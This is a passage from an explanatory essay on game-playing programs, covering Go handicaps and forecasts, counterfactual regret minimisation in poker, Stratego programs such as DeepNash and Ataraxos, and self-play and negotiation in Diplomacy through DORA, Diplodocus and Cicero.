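That experiment compared imitation with self-play, but did not test whether self-play works better if a program first learns from people. AlphaGo Master, the version that beat Ke Jie, learned from human games before improving through self-play. After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat it in 89 of 100 games. The two programs differed in other ways too, but a program clearly didn't need to start with human games to reach the highest level of the time.

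Human games saved a great deal of computation. Clark and Storkey trained their network for four days on one graphics card and estimated that it played at 4 or 5 kyu, a level that usually takes a person years of study. AlphaGo Zero generated about 30 times as many games as Maddison and colleagues had taken from KGS, and it searched before every move. Researchers in the 1990s did not have the computers to try AlphaGo Zero's method on a useful scale.

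Human game records may also have affected what researchers thought was worth trying. Maddison and colleagues wrote that many researchers had considered it impossible for a program to learn to evaluate Go moves well. Millions of human examples let them show otherwise without first solving the harder problem of learning from self-play. DeepMind might have developed AlphaGo Zero without this step, but it would probably have taken longer.

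Human game records made Go convenient to study once researchers had chosen it, but they don't explain why researchers moved from chess, because chess players had large archives too. Human records have a different use in Diplomacy, where a program has to cooperate with people as well as beat them.

### Ranks and handicaps

Above the kyu ranks, amateurs can reach about 7 dan, and professionals have a separate scale from 1 to 9 dan. The difference between two amateur ranks is roughly the number of handicap stones needed to make a game even. For example, a 5-kyu player takes four stones against a 1-kyu player. The weaker player plays Black and starts with these stones on the board, and White moves first.

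Handicaps can reveal a program's progress even when its opponent is much stronger. Suppose a program loses all 100 of its even games against a professional, improves for a year and loses another 100. Both results show only that its true win rate is probably below about 4%. But if it needed 15 stones to win half its games in the first year and 12 in the second, the improvement is clear. Chess players can also give odds by removing a piece, but this changes the usual balance of pieces and allows fewer small adjustments.

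Handicap games differ from even games because the player with extra stones can win just by protecting an early lead, while the opponent has to create complications. A handicap also depends on how two particular players match up, so someone who knows a program's weaknesses may be able to give it many more stones than its general level would suggest.

### Servers, tournaments and prizes

Go servers calculated programs' ranks from game results, as they did for people. In 2015, Tian and Zhu put three versions of their program on the KGS server, all of which chose moves without search. Each played about 100 games a day. The first version settled between 1 kyu and 1 dan, and the best at 3 dan. With tree search added, the program reached 5 dan, level with the strongest programs there. These ranks came from games against many different people, who could look for weaknesses over several months.

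Researchers could estimate a rank for a program that had no server rank from its games against familiar programs. Clark and Storkey based their estimate of 4 or 5 kyu on results against GNU Go, which they placed at 6 to 8 kyu, and Fuego, which they placed at 2 to 3 kyu. This works only if other researchers run the same opponent under the same conditions. Maddison and colleagues' network won 33% of its games against one version of Fuego when Fuego had ten seconds per move, and 56% when Fuego had five. They therefore also tested against programs that ran a fixed number of playouts per move, so that a faster computer would not make the opponent stronger.

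Programs also played each other in tournaments, including regular ones on KGS, where Tian and Zhu's program came third in January 2016. A tournament result ranks the programs by their play that day but doesn't measure how far they are from human players.

The Ing Cup matched its winning program against young human players. Its top prize expired in 2000 without a winner, and handicap games showed how far programs had been from winning it. In 1994 the champion program, Go Intellect, received a 15-stone handicap against young players and lost all three games. Games without a handicap could have shown only that the program was weaker than the players, not how much weaker.

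### From 29 stones to an even game

In 1998 Martin Müller, who later co-wrote *Go-bot, go*, gave the program Many Faces of Go a 29-stone handicap and won. Those stones covered 8% of the board before he made a move. Müller was a strong amateur who wrote Go programs himself, so he knew where they went wrong. The handicap probably made the program look weaker than it would have against an ordinary player of his rank.

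The table shows some of the best-known games since 1994. Handicaps are the stones given to the program.

| Year | Program | Opponent | Handicap | Program's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Go Intellect | Young players | 15 | Lost all three games |
| 1998 | Many Faces of Go | Martin Müller, amateur | 29 | Lost |
| 2008 | MoGo | Kim Myungwan, 8-dan professional | 9 | Won |
| 2010 | MogoTW | Catalin Taranu, 5-dan professional | 7 | Won |
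| 2012 | Zen | Takemiya Masaki, 9-dan professional | 5, then 4 | Won both games |
| 2013 | Crazy Stone | Yoshio Ishida, 9-dan professional | 4 | Won |
| 2014 | Crazy Stone | Norimoto Yoda, 9-dan professional | 4 | Won |
| 2014 | Crazy Stone | Franz-Josef Dickhut, 6-dan amateur | None | Won one game but lost the match |
| 2015 | AlphaGo | Fan Hui, 2-dan professional | None | Won 5–0 |

Most of these were single exhibition games against opponents of varying strength, so the table gives only a rough picture. It does show how much programs improved after researchers adopted Monte Carlo tree search in 2006, and how large a step AlphaGo was. Crazy Stone had needed a four-stone handicap to beat Ishida and Yoda. Silver and Hassabis report that AlphaGo could give the best existing programs four stones and still beat them, which suggested that it was already close to the level of top professionals.

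### Forecasts

In 1997, soon after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might be a hundred years or more before a computer beat people at Go. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, whose program Crazy Stone had just beaten Yoda with a four-stone handicap, told Wired that a win without a handicap might take another ten years. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui in 2015 and Lee Sedol in 2016. According to Fortune (2016), experts had not expected a program to beat a professional for at least a decade.

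The handicap results would have given a better forecast. A straight line through the five wins over professionals from 2008 to 2014, using Zen's four-stone win for 2012, reaches a handicap of zero in about 2017. But five games are very little to base a forecast on, and the last three were all at four stones, so someone in 2014 could reasonably have concluded that progress had stalled.

Both predictions also came before the methods that proved them wrong. Hut made his nine years before Monte Carlo tree search, and Coulom made his several months before the first deep networks that could predict moves well. The handicap record showed how quickly programs had been improving, but not that a new method was about to speed up their progress.

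### Handicaps above human level

The same scale works when the program is stronger, except that the human takes the stones. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games in Seoul against KataGo with a two-stone handicap. He resigned the first, then won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5. Lee Geon's Korean sports report *'인간이 AI 이겼다' 신진서, 카타고에 역전 우승* (2026) describes him as the first professional to win two official games in a row against KataGo at this handicap.

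Shin also had more time. He had five hours per game and then 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had at most 20 seconds for each move. In the 221-move final game, KataGo could have used at most about 37 minutes. It ran on four consumer graphics cards. Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports that it had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking. In games between people, both players can think during their opponent's turn.

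The newspaper estimated that the two stones gave Shin a lead of about 17 points at the start. Guancha's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) puts it at 18.5. Shin tried to keep this lead by avoiding fights. In the second game he chose a long, well-known opening sequence that settled a large part of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. In the third he concentrated on building territory, and an AI estimate of his winning chances never fell below 99%.

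The organisers meant the handicap stones and extra time to give both sides roughly equal chances, according to *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) by the Go teaching site Go Magic. Many people in the Go world still expected KataGo to win. Guancha cites a Korean newspaper's report that KataGo had beaten professionals overwhelmingly when they received two stones. In Korea JoongAng Daily's *Can't stop AI in Go*, Lee Sedol recalls losing to AI programs with two handicap stones.

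If the handicap made the match about even, KataGo was roughly two stones stronger than Shin under these conditions. Three games are too few to establish this precisely, since the 95% confidence interval for the win rate of a player who wins two of three runs from 9% to 99%. With more time, KataGo would probably have been harder to beat.

Several headlines left out the handicap, including PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* and Seoul Shinmun's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 '인간승리'…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026), which calls the result a "human victory" over the AI god of Go. Others, including Guancha's, mentioned the two stones. A reader who didn't know about the handicap would take the 2–1 score to mean that the best human player had overtaken KataGo, when he had won with a head start that only the weaker player receives.

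## Poker and Stratego: what the opponent cannot see

A Go program starts its search from the position on the board. A poker program, which can't see the opponent's cards, could estimate how likely each hand is and search from all of those hands, but it might still play badly. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) shows why with a game small enough to solve by hand.

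### The coin game

Player 1 looks at the result of a fair coin toss, which player 2 can't see. Player 1 then either sells the coin or asks player 2 to guess how it landed. If player 1 sells, they win $0.50 if the coin is heads and lose $0.50 if it is tails. If player 2 guesses, player 1 loses $1 when the guess is right and wins $1 when it is wrong. The numbers below are player 1's winnings, and player 2's are always the opposite.

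```
          Heads                      Tails
         /     \                    /     \
      Sell     Ask               Sell     Ask
      +0.5    /    \             -0.5    /    \
          Heads   Tails              Heads   Tails
           -1      +1                 +1      -1
```

Player 2 can't tell the two "Ask" positions apart, so they form one information set. The table shows player 1's best reply to different ways player 2 might guess.

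| Player 2 guesses heads | Player 1 with heads | Player 1 with tails | Player 1's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | Sells, +0.50 | Asks, +1.00 | +0.75 |
| 50% of the time | Sells, +0.50 | Asks, 0 | +0.25 |
| 25% of the time | Either, +0.50 | Either, −0.50 | 0 |
| Never | Asks, +1.00 | Sells, −0.50 | +0.25 |

Player 2 does best by guessing heads 25% of the time. No strategy can hold player 1's average payoff below zero, because player 1 can get zero by always selling.

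If we swap the sale values, so that player 1 gains 50 cents by selling tails and loses 50 cents by selling heads, player 2 should guess heads 75% of the time, even though the guessing stage is the same. The best way to guess therefore depends partly on what player 1 could have earned by selling, although player 1 can no longer sell by the time player 2 guesses. In Go, the best move depends only on the position and what can follow it.

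Suppose a program playing as player 2 used Go-style playouts, picking heads or tails at random for the hidden coin in each one. Both guesses would average zero, so the program would have no reason to prefer either. If it always guessed heads, player 1 could sell every head, ask about every tail and win an average of 75 cents a game. A search can't find the value of the guessing stage in isolation, because that value depends on which coins player 1 asks about, which depends in turn on how player 2 is going to guess.

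### Mixed strategies and exploitability

Guessing heads 25% of the time is a mixed strategy, in which the player chooses actions at random with set probabilities. Good poker strategies are mixed too. Brown and Sandholm (2019) point out that if a player bets only with the best possible hand, opponents will learn to fold whenever that player bets. The player therefore also has to bet some weak hands, but not so many that opponents profit by calling every time.

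In a two-player zero-sum game, a player who follows a Nash equilibrium strategy can't lose on average, whatever the opponent does, as long as the players alternate seats. Researchers measure a strategy by its exploitability, which is how much more it loses to the best possible opponent than an equilibrium strategy would. That opponent knows the strategy in advance but not the hidden cards. In the coin game, always guessing heads has an exploitability of 75 cents, and guessing heads 25% of the time has an exploitability of zero.

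A player's results may not reveal this weakness. If player 1 always sells, player 2 breaks even no matter how badly they would have guessed.

### Learning from regret

Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) lets a program approach an equilibrium by playing against itself. In their 2019 paper, Brown and Sandholm report that every competitive Texas hold'em program of at least the previous six years had used some version of it. In its basic form, the program repeats three steps:

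1. At each decision, it works out what each action would have earned against the opponent's current strategy.
2. It subtracts what its own current strategy earned there and adds the difference to a running total for the action, called the action's regret.
3. In the next round, it chooses between the actions with positive regret in proportion to their regrets. If none is positive, it chooses all actions equally often.

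Suppose both players in the coin game start by choosing each action half the time. When the coin is heads, player 1 would earn 0.50 by selling and an average of 0 by asking, so the even mixture earns 0.25:

| Action with heads | Would have earned | Mixture earned | Regret | Probability next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell | 0.50 | 0.25 | +0.25 | 100% |
| Ask | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0% |

If the regrets were +3 and +1 instead, player 1 would choose the two actions 75% and 25% of the time. (The full method also weights each regret by how likely chance and the opponent were to lead to that decision, which makes no difference here.)

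When the coin lands tails, the same calculation leads player 1 to ask every time. So in round two, every coin that player 2 has to guess is tails, and from round three player 2 always guesses tails. Player 1 now does better by asking about heads instead, and by round six asks about every head and sells every tail. Player 2's regret for not guessing heads then starts to grow.

The players keep adjusting to each other like this, but in two-player zero-sum games the average of all a player's strategies approaches an equilibrium. Player 2's average therefore approaches guessing heads 25% of the time. AlphaGo's developers could use the latest network from self-play because one best move is enough in Go. A program that uses basic CFR has to keep the average, since its latest strategy may be very easy to exploit.

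### Cepheus

Heads-up limit Texas hold'em is a form of poker for two players with fixed bet sizes. Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) report in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* that it has fewer possible states than checkers. Yet the first program to win a meaningful match against professional poker players, Polaris, did so 17 years after Chinook first won a game against the world checkers champion. The number of states can't explain the delay, and chance probably can't either, because TD-Gammon came close to the best backgammon players in the 1990s despite the dice. Hidden information is therefore the most likely reason, although checkers programmers also started earlier.

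Bowling and colleagues announced in 2015 that their program Cepheus had essentially solved the game. They used a faster version of CFR that keeps regrets from falling below zero, so the program can quickly return to an action that once looked bad if it proves useful. The calculation covered about 14 trillion distinct decisions and took 68.5 days on 200 computers.

Poker researchers measure winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand, and Cepheus has an exploitability of 0.986 on that scale. By "essentially solved," Bowling and colleagues mean that a lifetime of play is too short to distinguish the strategy from a perfect one. They imagine an opponent who knows Cepheus's strategy perfectly and plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years. After about 61 million hands, this opponent would still have roughly a one in 20 chance of being behind.

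The researchers also tested older programs against Cepheus and found that match results were a poor guide to the programs' weaknesses. Hyperborean, from 2009, lost 19 mbb a hand to Cepheus, and the 2008 version of Polaris lost 22. But the best possible opponent could win 441 mbb a hand from Hyperborean and 235 from Polaris. A professional hopes to win about 50 mbb a hand from a weaker player, so both programs had large weaknesses that ordinary opponents didn't find.

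### DeepStack and Libratus

In no-limit hold'em, players can bet any amount up to all their chips. Brown and Sandholm put the two-player game at 10^161 decision points, compared with 10^13 for the limit version. The no-limit game is far too large to solve directly with CFR, so programmers solve a simplified game that treats similar hands as identical and allows only a few bet sizes. This produces a rough strategy for the whole game, called a blueprint, which the program improves on by searching during play.

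This search has to avoid the problem in the coin game. Suppose that in the blueprint, player 1 asks player 2 to guess 75% of the coins that land heads and 50% of those that land tails. Heads would then make up 60% of the coins player 2 has to guess, so a search based on this figure would always guess heads. Player 1 could respond by asking only when the coin lands tails.

Brown and Sandholm describe a safer kind of search that gives the imagined player 1 another option. Before player 2 guesses, player 1 may take the amount they could have earned against the blueprint's guesses. If the new strategy gave player 1 a better result for either heads or tails, player 1 would refuse this amount and player 2 would lose more than with the blueprint. The search therefore finds a strategy that is no more exploitable than the blueprint. Their 2017 paper improves on this method by also considering what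 player 1 could have earned elsewhere in the game, such as by selling the coin.

These techniques were a key part of Brown and Sandholm's program Libratus, which beat four top professionals in January 2017. Libratus searched only when the rest of the hand was short enough to follow to the end, so it didn't have to estimate the value of unfinished hands. DeepStack, developed mainly at the University of Alberta, searched a few actions ahead and then used neural networks to estimate values. The networks required as input the probability that each player held each possible hand, as well as the bets and the cards on the table.

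### Pluribus and six-player poker

Brown and Sandholm's next program, Pluribus, played no-limit hold'em with six players. With more players, both DeepStack's type of search and searching to the end of every hand require a great deal of computation. Pluribus instead searched a limited distance and allowed each player four ways to continue from there: following the blueprint, or folding, calling or raising more often than the blueprint. An unbalanced strategy would do badly against at least one of these.

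Before acting, Pluribus also worked out what it would do with every hand it could be holding and balanced its bets across all of them. It then looked up the action for its actual cards.

| Program | Game | Opponents | Hands | Average win (mbb per hand) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cepheus | Two-player limit | Visitors to a website | 3.56 million | 170 |
| DeepStack | Two-player no-limit | 33 professionals | 44,852 | 492 |
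| Libratus | Two-player no-limit | Four top professionals | 120,000 | 147 |
| Pluribus | Six-player no-limit | Five professionals at a time | 10,000 | 48 |
| Pluribus | Six-player no-limit | One professional and five copies of Pluribus | 10,000 | 32 |

The programs can't be ranked by their win rates, because the games and the opponents were so different. Most visitors who played Cepheus quit before finishing one 100-hand match, and against the best fifth of the regular players, Cepheus's average win fell to 87 mbb.

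The evidence for Pluribus is weaker than the evidence for Libratus. Brown and Sandholm used AIVAT to reduce the effect of luck, and a one-sided test of the first experiment gave a p-value of 0.028. But the two-sided 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 97 mbb, so that result is borderline by itself. The interval for the second experiment is about 3 to 61 mbb, and together the two results are convincing evidence that Pluribus was better than its opponents.

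Pluribus needed little computing power even though poker players cannot see each other's cards. Its blueprint strategy took eight days to compute on one server, at a cost of about $144, and Pluribus played on two processors. AlphaGo used 1,920 processors and 280 graphics processors in its match against Lee Sedol.

### Why an equilibrium promises less with six players

A player who follows an equilibrium strategy can still lose on average in a game with more than two players. Brown and Sandholm's example is the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and tries to be as far as possible from the others. With three players, any evenly spaced arrangement is an equilibrium, such as 12, 4 and 8 o'clock on a clock face, or 1, 5 and 9.

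Suppose each player works out an equilibrium alone. Anna picks 12 from one equilibrium, Ben picks 1 from a second and Clara picks 7 from a third. Each has followed an equilibrium, but Anna and Ben end up side by side while Clara has half the ring to herself. This can't happen in a two-player zero-sum game, where any equilibrium strategy for one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other.

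CFR is also not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium with six players. Brown and Sandholm therefore aimed to beat strong human players consistently, and judged Pluribus by its results.

### What poker records leave out

Pluribus learned without any human games, and it would have learned less from poker records than AlphaGo did from Go records. Folded hands usually stay hidden, so a program trained only on hands shown at the end would have many examples of players calling a bet and none of players folding to one.

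A program would learn less from a poker record, even one that showed every card, than from a Go record of the same length. An expert's move in Go can be the best move in its position, but the best strategy for a poker hand may be to bet 30% of the time and check otherwise. A program would need records of many similar hands to estimate that percentage. It would also need to know what the player did with other cards, because a bluff works only if the player bets strong hands in the same way.

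### Search with beliefs

Pluribus and Libratus depended on blueprints made for poker. ReBeL, which researchers at Facebook described in 2020, extended AlphaZero's combination of search and self-play to games with hidden information by changing what counts as a position.

In the coin game, the guessing stage has no fixed value because player 2 doesn't know which coins player 1 asks about. But suppose both players know that player 1 asks about every tail and a third of the heads. A quarter of the coins that player 2 has to guess are then heads, so player 2 should guess tails and will win an average of 50 cents. For any probability p that the coin is heads:

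```
value to player 1 = −|1 − 2p|
```

This gives 0 when p is ½, −0.5 when p is ¼, and −1 when player 2 can be certain. The guessing stage therefore does have a definite value once p is given, and a network can learn to estimate it. ReBeL treated each combination of public events and such probabilities as a position. In self-play, it searched from these positions with CFR and trained its network on the results. If nothing is hidden, there is only one possibility, and the method becomes similar to AlphaZero's.

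At p = ½, both guesses have the same average payoff, but player 2 has to guess heads 25% of the time to avoid being exploited. The formula doesn't give this frequency, which is why ReBeL still needed CFR to balance its strategy.

*Student of Games* (2021) describes a DeepMind program that used a similar combination of search, self-play and beliefs. The same algorithm learned chess, Go, poker and Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives chase a fugitive whose location is usually hidden. It played all four well but was weaker than AlphaZero at chess and Go.

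A program that works this way must track a probability for each hand or arrangement of pieces a player might be hiding. This is manageable in Texas hold'em, which has 1,326 possible two-card hands, but in Stratego a player's hidden pieces have more than 10^33 possible arrangements.

### DeepNash

Stratego games also last much longer than poker hands, often hundreds of moves, which makes it hard to tell how much each move contributed to the result. DeepMind (2022) gave this as a reason why poker methods didn't transfer to Stratego.

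DeepMind's program DeepNash chose its moves without search, which avoided the problem of searching with hidden pieces. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a single neural network that arranged the pieces, estimated the value of a position, and chose which piece to move and where. Ordinary self-play could have made this network cycle between strategies, like the players in the coin game. DeepMind therefore penalised it for departing too far from a reference strategy, which allowed its play to settle. It then made the settled strategy the new reference and repeated the process.

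In April 2022 DeepNash won 42 of 50 games on the website Gravon and reached third place in the site's rankings. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, argue that these results overstated DeepNash's strength, because most strong players had left Gravon and the remaining ones didn't know they were playing a program. They had built a rival program, but DeepNash's later results support their argument. At the 2023 Stratego World Championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and it lost to most of the highest-ranked players it faced.

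### Ataraxos

Sokota and colleagues' program, Ataraxos, learned from 163 million games of self-play, about a thirtieth as many as DeepNash. They estimate that it cost less than $8,000 to train, compared with $3 million to $4.5 million for DeepNash. Much of the saving came from a simulator that ran millions of moves a second. Early in training, they also let the program change its strategy quickly but kept it close to random play. They then gradually slowed the changes and let it move further from random play. This damped the cycles without averaging old strategies.

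Unlike DeepNash, Ataraxos searched before each move. A separate network generated likely arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces, so Ataraxos didn't have to list all 10^33. This network had learned from self-play games where the true pieces were known. For each possible move, Ataraxos played out up to 40 moves from these arrangements and estimated who was winning at the end. The simulated players chose their moves without seeing each other's hidden pieces. Ataraxos then made the better moves somewhat more likely and picked a move at random using the new probabilities.

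Search improved Ataraxos by only about 120 Elo points, which meant a score of about 67% against the version without it. AlphaGo's complete program was rated almost 1,400 points above its policy network alone. Ratings from different games aren't directly comparable, and randomness narrows the gaps in Stratego, but Ataraxos clearly owed most of its strength to training. When Sokota and colleagues removed the limit that kept the search's choices close to those of the trained network, the program became about 360 points weaker than with no search at all, because it had learned to beat its own network's way of playing and other opponents played differently.

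In 2025 Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion with more major titles than any other player. Ataraxos won 15, lost one and drew four. The games took place over three weeks. Niemeijer received $1,000 for taking part and $100 for each win. He knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, so he could look for a weakness and use it again.

If the games were independent and the players evenly matched, Ataraxos would have had about a 1 in 3,900 chance of winning at least 15 of the 16 decisive games. The games weren't fully independent, because Niemeijer could change his approach between them, but this should have helped him. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 demonstration games at that year's World Championship, so its success wasn't limited to one opponent. These matches don't measure its exploitability, which nobody can calculate for a game as large as Stratego.

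Players found it hard to identify the program's pieces from their movements. The program also tried bluffs that people considered far too risky and avoided some that people often use. Zewe (2026) reports in *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* that the work appeared in *Nature* on 30 September 2026.

### Other games with hidden information

Sokota and colleagues used the same approach for Hanabi, a cooperative game in which players can't see their own cards, and for the Chinese card game dou dizhu. It did better than the best earlier programs at both. *Look-ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model* (2025) also found that search helped in large games with hidden information, where it won up to 80% of games against DeepNash's training method.

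Search isn't always necessary for superhuman play. In the strategy game Generals.io, players see only the map near their own territory. Straka and colleagues trained a program with plain self-play for a week on four graphics processors, and it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

Fog of War chess allows the closest comparison with a game of perfect information because it uses the ordinary chess board and pieces, but players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to. Zhang and Sandholm (2026) present Obscuro, the first superhuman program for this game, almost 30 years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov at ordinary chess. The gap is partly due to fewer programmers working on Fog of War chess, but Obscuro also needed new search methods for hidden information, which a faster version of Deep Blue's search would not have provided.

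## Diplomacy: simultaneous orders, seven players and negotiation

Diplomacy is a board game about the European powers in the years before the First World War. Allan Calhamer invented it in 1954. Like Go, it has no dice or cards, and everyone can see the whole board. But it has seven players instead of two, they all move at the same time, and they can rarely win without each other's help.

### The rules

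The map has 75 provinces, 34 of which contain supply centres. Each player starts with three or four centres and one army or fleet for each. Capturing more centres lets a player build more units, and a player who controls 18 centres wins. The remaining players can also agree to a draw.

Each turn starts with negotiation, when players talk privately and can promise anything. They then write one order for each of their units and reveal all the orders together. A unit can stay where it is, move to a neighbouring province or support another unit, including another player's. Fleets can also carry armies across water. All units are equally strong, so one unit can't push another out of a province by itself. If France attacks Munich from Burgundy and an Italian army in Tyrolia supports the attack, they outnumber an unsupported German army in Munich two to one, and it has to retreat.

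Researchers have mostly studied a version called no-press Diplomacy, in which players can't send messages and can communicate only through their moves.

### What kind of game it is

*No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) calls the game "non-stochastic" and "non-cooperative". The first term means deterministic, which is also how *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) describes the game. The second is a game theory term meaning that nothing forces players to keep their agreements, so it applies to Diplomacy even though the players cooperate all the time.

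Simultaneous orders give Diplomacy complete but imperfect information. In the no-press version, the uncertainty ends when players reveal their orders, so every turn starts from a position that everyone knows. With negotiation, a player may never learn what two neighbours have said to each other.

When a game ends in a draw, a common scoring system divides one win between the players:

```
score = (own centres)² / (sum of all players' centres²)
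```

Suppose five players are left, and A and B each take a centre from C:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centres before | 12 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Score before | 48% | 33% | 12% | 5% | 1% |
| Centres after | 13 | 11 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Score after | 52% | 37% | 5% | 5% | 1% |

The scores always add up to 100%, apart from rounding, so the seven players can't gain as a group. But A and B have both gained at C's expense. This can't happen in Go, where the only other player is the opponent.

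### Why self-play can fail

Self-play suits two-player zero-sum games like Go because an equilibrium strategy is safe against any opponent, including people who play differently from copies of the program. But a Diplomacy program needs allies, so it has to fit in with how they play.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, point out that two allies often have to choose the same place to attack. Suppose one player can attack Munich or Berlin, and an ally has to decide which attack to support without knowing the first player's order:

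| | Ally supports Munich | Ally supports Berlin |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Munich | Both gain | Neither gains |
| Attack Berlin | Neither gains | Both gain |

Both players choosing Munich is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both choosing Berlin. A program that trains with copies of itself may settle on Berlin and succeed every time. If human allies choose Munich 90% of the time, the same program will succeed with them only 10% of the time. More self-play won't correct this, because its copies also choose Berlin.

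### DORA with two players and with seven

Bakhtin and colleagues at Facebook tested self-play on two-player and seven-player versions of Diplomacy. Their program, DORA, learned without human games. Its method resembled AlphaZero's, but AlphaZero's kind of tree search doesn't work properly when players move simultaneously, so DORA looked one turn ahead and used regret minimization, as poker programs do, to find an approximate equilibrium among the players' possible orders.

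DORA couldn't consider every combination of orders, because a player with 17 units and an average of 26 legal orders for each has about 10^24 to choose from. A neural network proposed a small number of combinations, and DORA looked for improvements by changing the orders of a few neighbouring units at a time. In one position, only two of Austria's combinations could dislodge an important French unit, and choosing at random would find one of them about once in a million tries.

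The two-player version, France vs. Austria, uses the same map and rules. DORA played 26 games against top players of this version, who could practise against it first, and scored 87%. Diplomacy has no dice, but players can still be lucky when they guess each other's orders. After a correction for luck, DORA's score was 78%. A program that the researchers trained only to beat DORA won at least 86% of their games, which shows that DORA was not close to perfect.

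In the seven-player game, the researchers put one copy of a program among six copies of another. If the programs were equally good and played well together, the single copy would score one-seventh, or 14.3%. SearchBot was an earlier program that had learned from human games.

| Single program | Six opponents | Single program's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
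| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |
| Program that started from human play | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Program that started from human play | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA and SearchBot each did worse than average when playing against six copies of the other. If DORA were simply weaker, SearchBot should have done well against it. Two runs of DORA that used the same method with different random numbers also did badly against each other's copies. The most likely explanation is that each run learned its own conventions.

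Simultaneous orders and the huge number of possible moves can't be enough to make self-play fail, since it works in the two-player version, which has both. The seven-player game is harder to learn in other ways too, but a program that had merely learned too little would not have beaten SearchBot so heavily when most of the players were copies of it. Self-play had worked for Pluribus in six-player poker, perhaps because poker players have few chances to cooperate.

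### Diplodocus

Human games became useful again as a guide to what other players would do. Paquette and colleagues had trained DipNet, the first neural-network program for Diplomacy, on more than 150,000 human games. But imitation alone copies people's mistakes, and self-play that only starts from human games can gradually move away from the way people play.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, introduced a program called Diplodocus that kept human play as a reference throughout training. It used a version of a planning method called piKL, which predicts a player's choice from two things, how often people would make a move and how good the move is:

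```
probability of a move  ∝  human probability × e^(value / λ)
```

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and λ sets how closely the player follows human habits. Suppose people choose move A 80% of the time and move B 20%, but B is worth an average score of 25% and A only 20%. With λ = 0.1, the formula gives B a probability of 29%. With λ = 0.01, the probability rises to 97%. The program repeats the calculation for all the players until their predicted choices stabilize, because the value of each move depends on what the other players do.

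Diplodocus modelled the other players with a range of values of λ, so some stuck closely to human habits and others mostly chose the best move. It used a very low value for itself after the first turn, so it could predict human behaviour without having to copy it.

In 2022 the researchers ran a 200-game tournament with 62 human players and no messaging. Each game had one program and six people, who knew that a program was playing but not which country it controlled. The organisers paid people by the hour, not by their results, to discourage cheating.

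| Program | Games | Average score | Rank among 43 regular participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 50 | 27% | 1st |
| Diplodocus-Low | 50 | 26% | 3rd |
| BRBot | 50 | 23% | 6th |
| DORA | 50 | 13% | 32nd |

The two versions of Diplodocus trained with different values of λ. BRBot learned the best reply to a program that imitated people. The ranks come from Elo ratings, which adjust for the strength of the opponents and the country each participant played.

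DORA had beaten top players one-on-one, but it was only about average here. The 95% confidence interval for Diplodocus-High runs from about 19% to 35%, so it was clearly better than average. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't prove it was better than the best human players. Three experts who judged the games without knowing which program was which all chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest.

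Diplodocus still played in ways that surprised people. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who later worked on Diplomacy programs at Meta, recalls a game in which Diplodocus moved into one of his home centres, normally an act of war. It then repeatedly supported his units when they didn't need help, which he took as an offer to work together. When he left himself slightly open, it attacked him.

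### Cicero

Later in 2022, Meta (formerly Facebook) presented Cicero, which played the full game and negotiated in English. Self-play is even less suitable for learning to negotiate, since earlier programs trained this way had communicated successfully with each other in language that people couldn't understand. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues instead trained a language model on nearly 13 million messages from about 40,000 human games, as they describe in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*.

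The language model wrote the messages, but a separate planning program decided what they should be about. During each negotiation period, Cicero repeated these steps:

1. It predicted every player's orders from the board and its conversations, using piKL.
2. It chose orders for itself that would do well against those predictions.
3. It chose orders it would like the other player to make, from among those that player was likely to accept.
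4. It wrote possible messages to fit both sets of orders, and rejected any that its filters judged to be nonsense, inconsistent with the plan or harmful to its position.

Cicero could change its plan whenever a message arrived. In one test, it played France and proposed a truce to England. If England agreed, Cicero withdrew its fleet and moved its armies away from the coast. If England refused, Cicero attacked. If England asked for two important provinces as part of the deal, Cicero withdrew its fleet but kept its armies in place to defend those provinces.

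Experts rated unfiltered messages in 126 situations. They judged 93% of Cicero's messages to be consistent with its plan, compared with 76% for a language model given neither the plan nor the board state.

Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league with five-minute negotiation periods. The other players didn't know they were playing with a program. Cicero ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game, and second among the 19 who had played at least five.

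Cicero's average score was 25.8%, more than double its opponents' average of 12.4%. This comparison slightly overstates the result, because the seven scores in a game add up to 100%, so a higher score for Cicero lowers the average of the other six. Cicero scored about 1.8 times the 14.3% an average player would get, which is still a strong result.

### Tactics or persuasion?

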